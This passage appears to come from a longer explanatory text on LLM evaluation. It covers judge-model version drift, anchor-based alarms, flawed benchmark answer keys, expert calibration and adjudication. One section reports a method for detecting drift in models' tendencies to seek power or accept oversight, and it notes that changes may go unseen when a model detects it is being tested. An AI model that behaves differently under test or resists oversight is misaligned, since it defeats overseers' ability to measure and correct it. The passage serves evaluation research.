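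In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found a robust gain in accuracy in only one of the upgrades they tested, from a very small Qwen model to a slightly larger one, though companies often assume that a newer judge will be better or at least stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals, whose soundness human reviewers had already rated. They recorded the average score and how much of each judge's top 30% changed with the new version. They also ran each version twice to see how much the top 30% changes when the judge stays the same.

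| Change of judge | Shift in average score (standard deviations) | Top 30% that changed | Points beyond ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 |

The new Gemma was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43). These changes largely cancelled, so an evaluator who looked only at averages would have worried least about Gemma. No formula that converts old scores to new ones can correct for this change, because two proposals with the same old score can have different new scores.

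The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal and found more defects in the flawed ones, so an evaluator who read only its comments would have noticed nothing wrong. On a set of programming reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad. A judge that works well on one task therefore still needs to be checked on other tasks.

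Zhang and Yang propose having a new judge make about 200 judgements on an anchor set before it scores anything important. If more than half the scores are identical, or they no longer separate sound work from flawed work, the evaluator should not use the new judge. If the old and new judges' rankings of the anchors differ more than either judge's rankings differ between two runs, the evaluator should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the average score has moved, a correction is enough. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the rule needs more testing.

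They then applied the rule to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors, so a correction was needed under the rule. On the wider set of proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations, and the two judges disagreed on whether a proposal reached the required score in 33% of cases. Correcting the scores with the anchors reduced this to 19%. The anchors understated the shift here but overstated it for Gemma (0.30 on the anchors against 0.11 on the wider set). An anchor set made up of especially clear or flawed examples is useful for detecting a change in a judge, but less reliable for measuring the size of that change.

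All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the judge has changed, but a provider may not announce the change. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations that keeps a permanent record of every run, including the judge's identity, the average and median scores, and the share of results that triggered an alert. It compares each new run with baselines from two earlier periods, which can reveal sudden or gradual changes in the scores. Because the scores come from live results, a drop alone does not show whether the judge or the product caused it.

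### An alarm that tells the judge from the product

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds an anchor set to this kind of monitoring. The anchors are a fixed set of items that people score before monitoring begins, and those scores never change. While the judge scores the product's new outputs, the system regularly gives it a randomly chosen anchor to score again. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge must have changed.

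For each anchor, Li calculates a gap between the judge's score *y* and the human score *h*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

*g* = (*y* − *h* + 1) / 2

This is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree, higher when the judge is more generous than the human, and lower when it is harsher. The baseline *q* is the average gap over the whole anchor set when monitoring starts, so a judge that was always slightly generous does not set off the alarm.

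The human scores are the same at the start and later, so they cancel when the system compares the average gap with the baseline, and an incorrect human score shifts both gaps equally. Subtracting the human scores mainly reduces noise, since the judge and the human both tend to give low scores to poor items. The evaluator needs the human scores after an alarm, to tell whether the new judge is closer to people than the old one, because a judge that was too generous and has become accurate also sets off the alarm.

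The alarm works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

*e* = 1 + λ(*q* − *g*)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the system chooses from earlier anchors only. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, with the sign reversed. If the judge has not changed, *e* averages 1 and neither gambler can expect to make money. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that a gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

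With *R* scoring criteria, the system has 2*R* gamblers and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 2*R*/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For one criterion and an α of 10%, the threshold is 20.

Suppose the baseline is 0.50, every anchor now has a gap of 0.46 and the bet is 1. A gap of 0.46 means that the judge scores items 0.08 below the human, when it used to match them on average. Each anchor multiplies the first gambler's wealth by 1.04:

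| Anchors scored since the change | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 7.11 |
| 76 | 19.7 |
| 77 | 20.5 |

The alarm sounds at the 77th anchor. Real gaps vary, which delays the alarm. If the gaps alternated between 0.36 and 0.56, with the same average, it would sound about ten anchors later.

How long this takes depends on how often the system includes an anchor. Collecting 77 anchors takes 385 of the product's outputs at one anchor for every five outputs, and 1,540 at one for every twenty.

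More commonly, people run a statistical test on recent anchors every time a new score arrives and raise an alarm when the result is significant at the 5% level. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and over hundreds of tests those chances add up. In Li's experiments, this practice raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method.

### Which alarm counts

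A second system raises an alarm when the judge's scores for new product outputs fall. A harsher judge can also set off this alarm, so Li uses a *guard window* to decide whether the product or the judge changed. After the product alarm sounds, the team waits for a set number of further outputs before attributing the drop to the product. If the anchor alarm has sounded by the end of that window, the team attributes the drop to the judge instead.

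Li tested the method on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) and TL;DR (summaries). Each run had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. In one set of experiments, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores, by at most 0.07 on any criterion.

| Anchor set | How often the judge scores one | Change detected, HelpSteer2 | Change detected, TL;DR |
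|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items | Every 20 outputs | 7% | 7% |
| 150 items | Every 8 outputs | 62% | 38% |
| 200 items | Every 5 outputs | 100% | 83% |

With the smallest set, the judge scored about 45 anchors after the change, which was rarely enough to detect such a small shift. Even with the largest set, detection typically came about 500 outputs after the change.

This test is a weak check of whether the method identifies the right cause, because a more generous judge can't set off an alarm for falling scores. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, in some runs combined with a real decline in the product. On HelpSteer2, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product alone in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 outputs, and in 10 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the larger window reduced these errors from 5 to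 0.

Having too few anchors can lead the system to blame the wrong cause, which can be worse than a missed alarm. In another test with an artificially harsh judge on HelpSteer2, the system blamed an unchanged product in 48 of 60 runs when it used the 50-item anchor set, because the product alarm sounded long before the anchor alarm. This never happened with 200 items and more frequent scoring, and that larger set-up still cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every output. A team with a better product alarm needs more anchors.

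If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the rule attributes the drift only to the judge, so the team has to check the product again after correcting or replacing the judge. The rule may also miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as programming, because a single alarm combines the anchors from all topics.

### Detecting change without a standard of correctness

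An evaluator may not need expert answers just to detect whether a model's behaviour has changed. Kaplan's method tests for drift in a model's *disposition*, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being switched off. The evaluator puts the same questions to two versions of a model and uses another model, the classifier, to sort the replies into categories. The evaluator then compares how often each version gave the reply that counts as aligned.

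Two of Kaplan's three sets of questions contained 30 basic questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan treated the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent cases. One set was about whether the model seeks more resources or power than it needs, and the other was about whether it accepts human oversight. The third set contained 35 harmful requests.

Kaplan first ran each version twice to check how much the results vary when nothing has changed. On the questions about self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of this variation came from the models' randomness and little from the classifier, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

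Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers. The smallest drift the method could reliably detect was about 3 points for a model whose replies varied little and up to 11 points for one whose replies varied more. "No change" therefore means only that any change was probably too small for the method to detect reliably.

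If the classifier makes the same mistakes on both versions of a model, it will show no drift on average when the model hasn't changed. But those mistakes can still make a real change look smaller, as they did with the judge in the previous section. In a separate check, Kaplan's classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. It labelled 54% of one model's medical answers harmful, which suggests a true figure of about 70%.

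The classifier must also stay the same. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply, which lets an evaluator who changes classifiers rescore both versions with the new one.

The results also depend heavily on whether the model reasons before answering. When Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on data that was 75% harmful, its self-interest score fell by only 1.2 points with reasoning on, which could be chance. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points worse than a version trained only on correct advice. A company that tests a model with reasoning on but deploys it with reasoning off to save money could miss nearly all of the drift.

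Kaplan's method can't show whether a model was acceptable to begin with, or whether a new answer to a medical question is better than the old one. Kaplan decided which replies count as aligned, so the direction of any drift depends on that judgement. The method also misses changes in behaviour that none of the questions cover, changes that the classifier can't recognise, and changes that don't appear when a model detects that it is being tested. Kaplan tested only two small models with deliberately induced drift, so the method's performance on providers' own updates is unknown.

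Kaplan's method requires few enough resources to run after every update. Experts can then read a sample of the questions on which the two versions gave different answers, which leaves them less to read, and judge whether the change was an improvement. They should still check some unchanged answers, since both versions can be wrong.

### Keeping an anchor set useful

Anchors become less useful as their labels go out of date. For example, medical guidelines may change, so that an answer experts once accepted is now wrong. A judge that follows the new guideline will then disagree with the old labels. The anchor alarm will correctly detect that the judge has changed, but the evaluator might mistake the change for a fault.

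Anchors can also leak into training data. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen judge could identify 29% of the proposals in their study, compared with 12% for the older one. The gap between the judges was somewhat larger on proposals that either judge recognised, but these were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause. A private anchor set reduces this risk, but people can still tune a judge to it without meaning to. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt (2026)* warns that repeatedly adjusting a prompt against fixed test cases can improve results on those cases alone. It recommends keeping a separate set that nobody uses for adjustments and regularly adding new examples.

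Finally, anchors can stop resembling current work. A question that every current model answers correctly no longer helps to tell them apart. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks (2026)* drops items that are very easy or very hard for all the reference models, and writes new ones when a model falls outside the range the anchors cover. It places the new items on the difficulty scale defined by the old ones, so scores remain comparable.

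Replacing the whole anchor set at once would break the series, because nobody could tell a change in the judge from a difference between the sets. The evaluator can prevent this by having the same judge score both sets in the same week. Suppose the judge scores 0.05 higher than people on the old anchors and 0.09 higher on the new ones. The difference of 0.04 comes from the items and their labels, so the evaluator subtracts it from later results. If the judge scores 0.12 higher than people on the new anchors next quarter, the evaluator records 0.08 in the series.

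This assumes that a later change in the judge would affect both sets equally. Gemma's change would have affected them differently if one set had contained more weak proposals. The new set should therefore have a similar mix of quality, and it is safer to replace a quarter of the anchors at a time than all of them. Each replacement also adds some error. If each adds a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the standard error after nine replacements is 0.03.

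Educational testing has more elaborate versions of this method. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks (2026)* links each period's results to a reference period through shared items, gives more weight to items with more responses, and drops items whose estimates are numerically unstable. An evaluator who uses this approach should not drop anchors just because the judge's scores on them have moved, since those are the anchors that reveal drift. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation (2025)* links sets of questions by having the same models answer all of them. This is easier with models than with people because models don't get tired or improve with practice. An evaluator could use a few open-weight models with saved weights in this way for years.

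Before retiring any anchors, the evaluator should have the current judge score the entire old set and compare the average with the original baseline. Otherwise, a drift too small to trigger the alarm will become part of the new baseline, and several such drifts could add up unnoticed. Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm. With an α of 10%, a team that restarts the alarm every quarter should expect up to four false alarms in ten years. If that is too many, the team can choose a smaller α.

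The new anchors need labels from current experts, whose standards may differ from those of the experts who labelled the old set, so the current experts should also label a random sample of the old anchors without seeing the original labels. If their labels differ on average from the old ones, the evaluator can ask whether the professional standard has changed or only the panel. When the standard has changed, as with a new medical guideline, the evaluator should keep the old labels, add the new ones with the date, and score the judge against both for a time.

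## When the expert answer is wrong or only one of several good ones

An expert's answer can be wrong from the start, or it can go out of date, as when a medical guideline changes. Most tests compare a model's answer with one reference answer per question, so a model loses marks for avoiding the expert's mistake. Even when the reference is correct, a model can lose marks for giving a different good answer that the expert didn't write down.

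### How reference errors cap a score

Suppose experts have answered a set of yes-or-no questions and are right 90% of the time. If a model's errors are independent of theirs, it matches the reference when both are right and when both are wrong. For a model with true accuracy *m*,

score = 0.9 × *m* + 0.1 × (1 − *m*) = 0.1 + 0.8 × *m*

| Model's true accuracy | Score against the experts' answers |
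|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 98% | 88.4% |
| 90% | 82% |

The model that is right 98% of the time makes a fifth as many mistakes as the experts, but its score of 88.4% makes it look slightly worse than they are. Differences between models also shrink, since an 8-point gap in accuracy becomes a 6.4-point gap in score. When questions have many possible wrong answers, a model rarely gets credit for matching an expert's mistake, so its score is close to 0.9 × *m*.

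If the experts are wrong on 10 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will match them on 90. A model can match them on more than 90 only by repeating some of their errors. One that matches them on 95 has repeated at least five, possibly because it saw the answer key in training.

As in the hundred-case example, reference errors can also inflate a model's apparent overconfidence. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 98% confidence, they match these experts' answers only 88.4% of the time, so the model appears overconfident by 9.6 points. This false gap is 8 points at 90% confidence and 4 points at 70%, and it disappears at 50%. In a reliability diagram, the gap would be widest at the highest confidence levels, as is common in models that really are overconfident.

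### Auditing the answer keys

The most disputed answer key belongs to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the set of very difficult questions mentioned earlier. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers normally accepted a question only if several leading models failed it, and they did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full.

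Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions whose expert answer is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the 760 sound questions that models solve and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that finds the right answer will not match the specialist's answer. The share of questions with a wrong answer rises from 5% to about 21%.

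*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that researchers at FutureHouse checked all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in the exam, using independent experts and their own AI agent for searching scientific literature. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

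HLE's makers replied with lower figures. They had already recruited students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions, and had removed or revised questions after the first round. When an auditor flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The makers estimate from this work that experts dispute 15.4% of the public questions. FutureHouse's audit also prompted a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, where the figure was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question.

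The benchmark's makers argue that a lone reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that confirms an answer, and that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work and are hard to find in print. Both are good reasons to consult several experts. But a question's author also has a reason to defend it, and an answer that nobody else can verify is a poor standard for grading a model. Even if only 15.4% of answers are disputed, a model that was always right would score only about 85% if all of those answers were wrong.

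Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. When a question seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections. The researchers kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The original answer to one medical question wrongly placed the cause of a complete oculomotor nerve palsy in the reticular formation rather than the midbrain.

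Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, so not all 1,143 original answers were wrong. The models' scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, but by 10 points on all text-only questions. Changed questions therefore made up about a quarter of the text-only set. The seven models in the main results gained between 8 and 12 points and stayed in the same order.

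Correcting the questions also made the models look better calibrated. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the full set, and from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. (HLE's measure gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does.) The remaining 36 points suggest most of the model's apparent overconfidence was real. Models also helped find the faults and suggest the repairs, which may have moved some answers towards those models tend to produce. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the Qwen model in those results gained no more than the other models.

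### An audit that starts from the model's failures

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked faculty and graduate researchers to review six benchmarks in their own subfields. For each apparent error, the reviewers decided whether the fault lay with the model, the question and its reference answer, or the grading. On the three benchmarks that draw on published exercises and examinations, they attributed only 4 of 152 apparent errors to the model. Many of the others were grading faults. In one case, the automatic grader gave the model no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6·*P*/18.

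The corrected scores are much higher, though part of the rise comes from how the researchers chose questions. On four of the benchmarks, they audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and dropped the flawed ones. For HLE's physics questions, this reduced the set from 202 to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If the model had earned nothing on the 86 dropped questions, removing them would have raised its score to 82% without any other correction. Flawed questions should be removed, but the researchers didn't check the questions the model had passed, where a wrong answer key might have raised its score.

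The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, is stronger. The reviewers repaired 29 questions and dropped one. With the same grader before and after, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. But the reviewers could read the model's responses, so a persuasive derivation may have influenced some of their repairs.

Many audits start from the models' failures, which saves experts a lot of time. In a check of statistics exams described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers reviewed only questions that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among one exam's 25 multiple-choice questions. This method misses any wrong key that the models agree with, so the true number may be higher. Checking a random sample of the questions that models "passed" would help estimate how many such errors remain.

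Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Gema and colleagues had experts relabel the older exam MMLU in 2025, and the corrections changed models' measured performance. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) cite that work as a precedent in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, where they audit a test that asks models to choose the dictionary sense of a word. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, and three lexicographers reviewed them independently. A label changed only when two of the three agreed. The audit changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. On the corrected test, the three best families of models are statistically tied at about 95%.

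*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that, in a test of difficult images, 42% to 48% of the errors by the five most accurate models were on images with a suspect label. But for about half of the test images, the only evidence against the label was that two model judges rejected it. Those judges may share errors with the tested models, so they may have blamed the label for a model's mistake.

### A study of "response drift"

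An audit can correct a wrong answer key, but a single reference answer still can't represent every good answer to an open question. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI systems' responses with a single expert-validated answer to each of 62 questions. The questions covered reasoning, mathematics, programming, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. Each of 47 volunteers put every question to every system and rated all 620 responses, for a total of 29,140 ratings.

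The scale ran from 1 (completely unfaithful to the reference) to 5 (completely faithful). The researchers converted each rating *R* into a deviation:

deviation = (5 − *R*) / 4

A rating of 5 counts as 0% deviation, a 3 as 50% and a 1 as 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4%. The other eight systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, averaged between 77.6% and 80.5%, equivalent to an average rating just below 2.

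Specialists with at least five years' experience wrote the references, and at least two others reviewed each one until everyone agreed on its essential content. None had ties to the models' developers. The writers used a neutral style and aimed for 150 to 400 words. The raters trained on practice questions, saw the responses in varied orders without the systems' names, and agreed well with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79).

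The blinding was weaker than it sounds, because the raters had collected the responses from each system's website and may have recognised some of them. They also rated answers to questions from every field, so a lawyer, for example, would have judged programming answers. Their high agreement does not rule out a shared preference for something other than quality, as with the crowdworkers who rated news summaries.

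Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how close each response was to one reference answer, not whether it was correct. This would exaggerate the gap between the two leading systems and the other eight if those eight gave good answers of a different kind. They argue that style alone cannot explain the result, because all the references had the same style, yet the gap ranged from 0 to 73 points depending on the question. Automated measures of similarity in meaning, wording and length also did not predict the ratings.

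The varying gap is evidence against a uniform dislike of some systems' style, but it could also arise if some questions have only one good answer and others have many. The failure of the automated measures does not show what the human ratings measured. Claude and ChatGPT were 33.5 points apart in the ratings but only 1.2 points apart in automated similarity. ChatGPT may have made errors that the software missed, or the raters may have penalised sound answers that differed from the reference.

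A reference answer on how a small office should protect its files from ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, might recommend keeping a backup on a disconnected drive and training staff to recognise suspicious emails. One model recommends online backups that keep old versions of each file, and limits on who can change them. Another says that antivirus software makes backups unnecessary. A rater who compares each response with the reference could reasonably give both a 2, although the first is good advice and the second is dangerous. Adding more raters would make the average of 2 more precise, but it would not distinguish the two responses.

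If Aledhari and colleagues had mixed other experts' answers in with the models' responses, and those answers had also deviated by 50%, Claude's 47% would be no more than the usual difference between experts. The researchers could also test some of the mathematics and programming answers without the references, for example by running the code.

The "drift" in the study's title is divergence rather than change over time. Volunteers collected and rated all the responses between December 2025 and February 2026, and nobody compared an earlier version of any system with a later one. Aledhari and colleagues call the results a snapshot and leave tracking over time to future work.

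### Accepting more than one answer

Aledhari and colleagues recommend rating responses against several valid references, though they did not test this. The evaluator collects answers from several experts independently and compares each response with the closest expert answer. Suppose a question has three equally good answers, and each expert picks one at random. A model that always gives one of the three will match a single expert 33% of the time, at least one of three experts 70% of the time, and at least one of six 91% of the time.

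More references also bring more mistakes. If each expert is wrong 10% of the time, independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six references is wrong. The evaluator can reduce this risk by having other experts approve each reference before it is used. The number of references must also stay the same across models and over time, because adding references can raise a score based on the closest match but never lower it.

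Another method is to list the points that any acceptable answer must contain and the errors it must avoid. For the ransomware question, an answer might have to recommend keeping a copy of the files that an attacker on the office network can't change, and it must not say that backups are unnecessary. The first model passes and the second fails, even if their wording is very different from the expert's. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench work in a similar way.

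If one expert writes such a list, it can have the same fault as a single reference, because that expert's preferences may become requirements. To check for this, the evaluator can use the list to score answers by experts who did not help write it. If good answers often lack a point, that point should be optional. A list also misses errors that its writers did not anticipate, so graders need a way to flag anything else that is wrong or dangerous.

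For multiple-choice questions, the spread of expert answers can show which other options are defensible. *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* reports how often models chose clinicians' most popular answer, and how often they chose one whose share of the votes was within 10 or 20 percentage points of it. If clinicians' votes split 45%, 38% and 17%, only the second option counts as close to the most popular one. According to the study, the most popular answer may not be the best one.

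Sometimes the answer options are too finely divided. The three lexicographers in Philippov and colleagues' audit agreed only moderately on the hardest words, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.54. Merging closely related senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. Merging makes sense when the distinction has no practical use, but a test that merges two drug doses because experts confuse them would hide a real problem.

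An evaluator who has only one reference answer per question can still record whether a response's difference from it matters. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, 68 of 160 chatbot responses differed from the majority expert answer. Reviewers judged that 49 of those were a safety concern and the other 19 were not.

It also helps to report mismatches separately for questions on which the experts disagreed. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* describes a test on 150 social media posts. Two experts had initially disagreed on 63 of them. Gemini 3 Flash differed from the final label on 29 of those 63 posts (46%) and on 23 of the 87 on which the experts had agreed (26%), and the second figure is better evidence of real mistakes.

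### When experts are too sure of themselves

Experts can be overconfident too, and their stated confidence may be a poor guide to how many reference answers are wrong. HLE's contributors had to supply a detailed solution with every answer, yet other experts later disputed many of the answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians wrote questions for AI models. In several cases, mathematicians found a mistake in their own question while writing out the full solution, which led to a corrected answer.

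An evaluator who assumes experts are right as often as they say they are can badly underestimate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model matches the experts on 84% of yes-or-no questions, and the experts say they are 95% sure of their answers. Solving the earlier formula for the model's accuracy, with 95% in place of 90%, gives (0.84 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 88%. If the experts are right only 85% of the time, the model's accuracy is (0.84 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 99%.

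Roger Cooke's classical model (1991) measures experts' reliability by testing them on questions with known answers, then gives more weight to those who do well. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked experts to predict future price changes and tested them on past ones. Each expert privately gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.

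Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the usual procedure. The test questions are called *seed questions*. For each one, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should find about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the bins. If the actual counts are *n_k* and the expected counts are *e_k*, the statistic

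*T* = 2 Σ *n_k* · ln(*n_k* / *e_k*)

measures how far apart they are. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, so 1 is the best score.

The *information score* rewards narrow ranges. For one question it is

Σ *p_k* · ln(*p_k* / *r_k*)

where *p_k* is the probability of each bin (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and *r_k* is the share of the plausible range that the bin covers. The expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions. Multiplying it by the calibration score gives the expert's weight, before scaling so that the weights add up to 100%.

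Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same range every time, with 50 as the middle value:

| Expert | 5% to 95% range | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 70 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 96.6% |
| B | 45 to 55 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.76 | 1.8% |
| C | 10 to 90 | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.5% |

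Expert B is overconfident. B's ranges are the most informative, but they contain the truth on only 12 of the 20 questions when they should contain it on about 18. Expert C is too cautious, and C's ranges are so wide that they give little information. The method also allows a calibration cut-off, below which an expert gets no weight.

### Does weighting experts help?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises a comparison by Cooke and Goossens on 45 cases. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 44 of them, and in 27 of those they also did better than the single best expert. However, Cooke and Goossens measured success by the product of calibration and information, the same formula that sets the weights. They also seem to have scored the combined estimates on the same seed questions used to set the weights. A fairer test would use new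 questions and a different measure.

Other evidence is less favourable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Equal weighting is also much easier because it doesn't require seed questions.

Critics also point out that, unlike the Brier score, the calibration score does not always reward experts most for stating what they believe. The weights can depend heavily on the choice of seed questions. If one of the true values below Expert B's ranges and one of those above had fallen inside instead, B's calibration score would have risen to 0.10 and B's weight from 2% to 25%.

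Calleo adds that the calibration score treats seed questions as independent, though they often are not. If ten of them ask about food prices in different countries in the same year, one unexpected drought could put most of the true values outside an expert's ranges and make the expert seem badly overconfident. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the seed questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

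The seed questions may be more useful than the weights for evaluating an AI system. A hospital could add 20 or more past cases with known outcomes to the panel's work without saying which they are, and give the same cases to the model. Cooke's scores suit numerical estimates such as length of stay, while the Brier score suits diagnoses with a stated probability. The results would show whether the experts or the model are overconfident, and would estimate the experts' accuracy better than their own confidence does. The cases should come from different periods and causes, and the model must not have seen them in training. If the known outcomes contradict the whole panel, the seed questions can reveal a shared mistake that weighting the experts cannot correct.

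## Deciding who was right when model and expert differ

Test questions with known answers show how reliable a panel is in general, but an evaluator also has to settle the particular cases where a model and an expert disagree. *Adjudication* is a further, independent decision on an item where assessors differ. It can show which answer was better on those items, but measuring the model's overall accuracy also requires checking cases where the model and the expert agreed.

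### An adjudication procedure

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and recommends stopping a blood thinner before a tooth extraction, while a specialist recommends continuing it. A second specialist who has not worked on the case should decide who was right, because the first has a reason to defend their own answer. Ideally, the second specialist answers the question alone before seeing either recommendation.

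The evaluator then shows the adjudicator both answers in random order, labelled A and B. Writing style can reveal which answer is the model's, so the evaluator should edit both to a similar length and format, as the Boston team did with its lists of diagnoses. The evaluator should also ask the adjudicator to guess which answer came from the model. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

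The adjudicator should give reasons and cite evidence, such as a guideline or a laboratory result. Otherwise, the adjudicator can favor an answer because it is fluent, and a colleague will have no evidence to check.

The form should allow "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" and "cannot be decided" as well as a choice between A and B. Otherwise, adjudicators have to count one of two good treatment plans as an error. Suppose they find the model wrong on 20 of 48 disagreements, the expert wrong on 18, both acceptable on 6 and the last 4 undecidable. The model then made between 20 and 24 errors on these cases, and the evaluator should report both figures. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) suggests handling unclear test results similarly, by calculating performance once with them counted as positive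 and once with them counted as negative.

The evaluator should keep the original answers and record every reversal and the reason for it. Adjudicators may drop their own first answer after reading A or B, or a later test result may overturn their verdict. An adjudicator who often switches to the model's answer may be learning from it or merely finding it persuasive, and the evidence the adjudicator cites helps the evaluator tell which.

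### Who or what should decide

A third reader is the usual choice, but there are others:

| Method | Cost | Delay | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third reader | One more expert's time | Days | Limited, because the reader has similar training and often the same incomplete record |
| Consensus panel | Several experts' time | Weeks | Removes individual slips but not shared mistakes, and members influence one another |
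| Later outcome | Low if records already exist | Days to years | High, unless the answer changed what happened |
| Formal check, such as running code or checking a proof | Low to run, sometimes high to prepare | Minutes to months | High, if someone has confirmed that it tests the right claim |

Outcomes are often the best of these for medical questions, but they may exist for only some patients. If a hospital biopsies only the skin lesions that the model or the doctor found suspicious, its results will omit the cancers that both missed. Statisticians call this *verification bias*.

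### Why checking only the disagreements flatters the model

Checking only the disagreements seems efficient, because the model and the expert are probably both right on most of the others. But it misses every error they share. Suppose they each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are wrong on 5%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The shared-error formula from earlier gives this table:

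| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 926 | 24 | 950 |
| **Model wrong** | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The model and the expert disagree on 48 of 1,000 cases, and a perfect adjudicator finds the model wrong on 24 of the 48. If the evaluator assumes that the other 952 answers are right, the model appears to be 97.6% accurate when its true accuracy is 95%, and more than half of its errors go uncounted. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would give about the same figure, since it would also find the model wrong on about half of them.

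The size of the bias depends on how many errors the model and the expert share. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only two or three cases, and the reported accuracy would be just over 95%. If they made all the same errors, there would be no disagreements to check, and the model would appear perfect.

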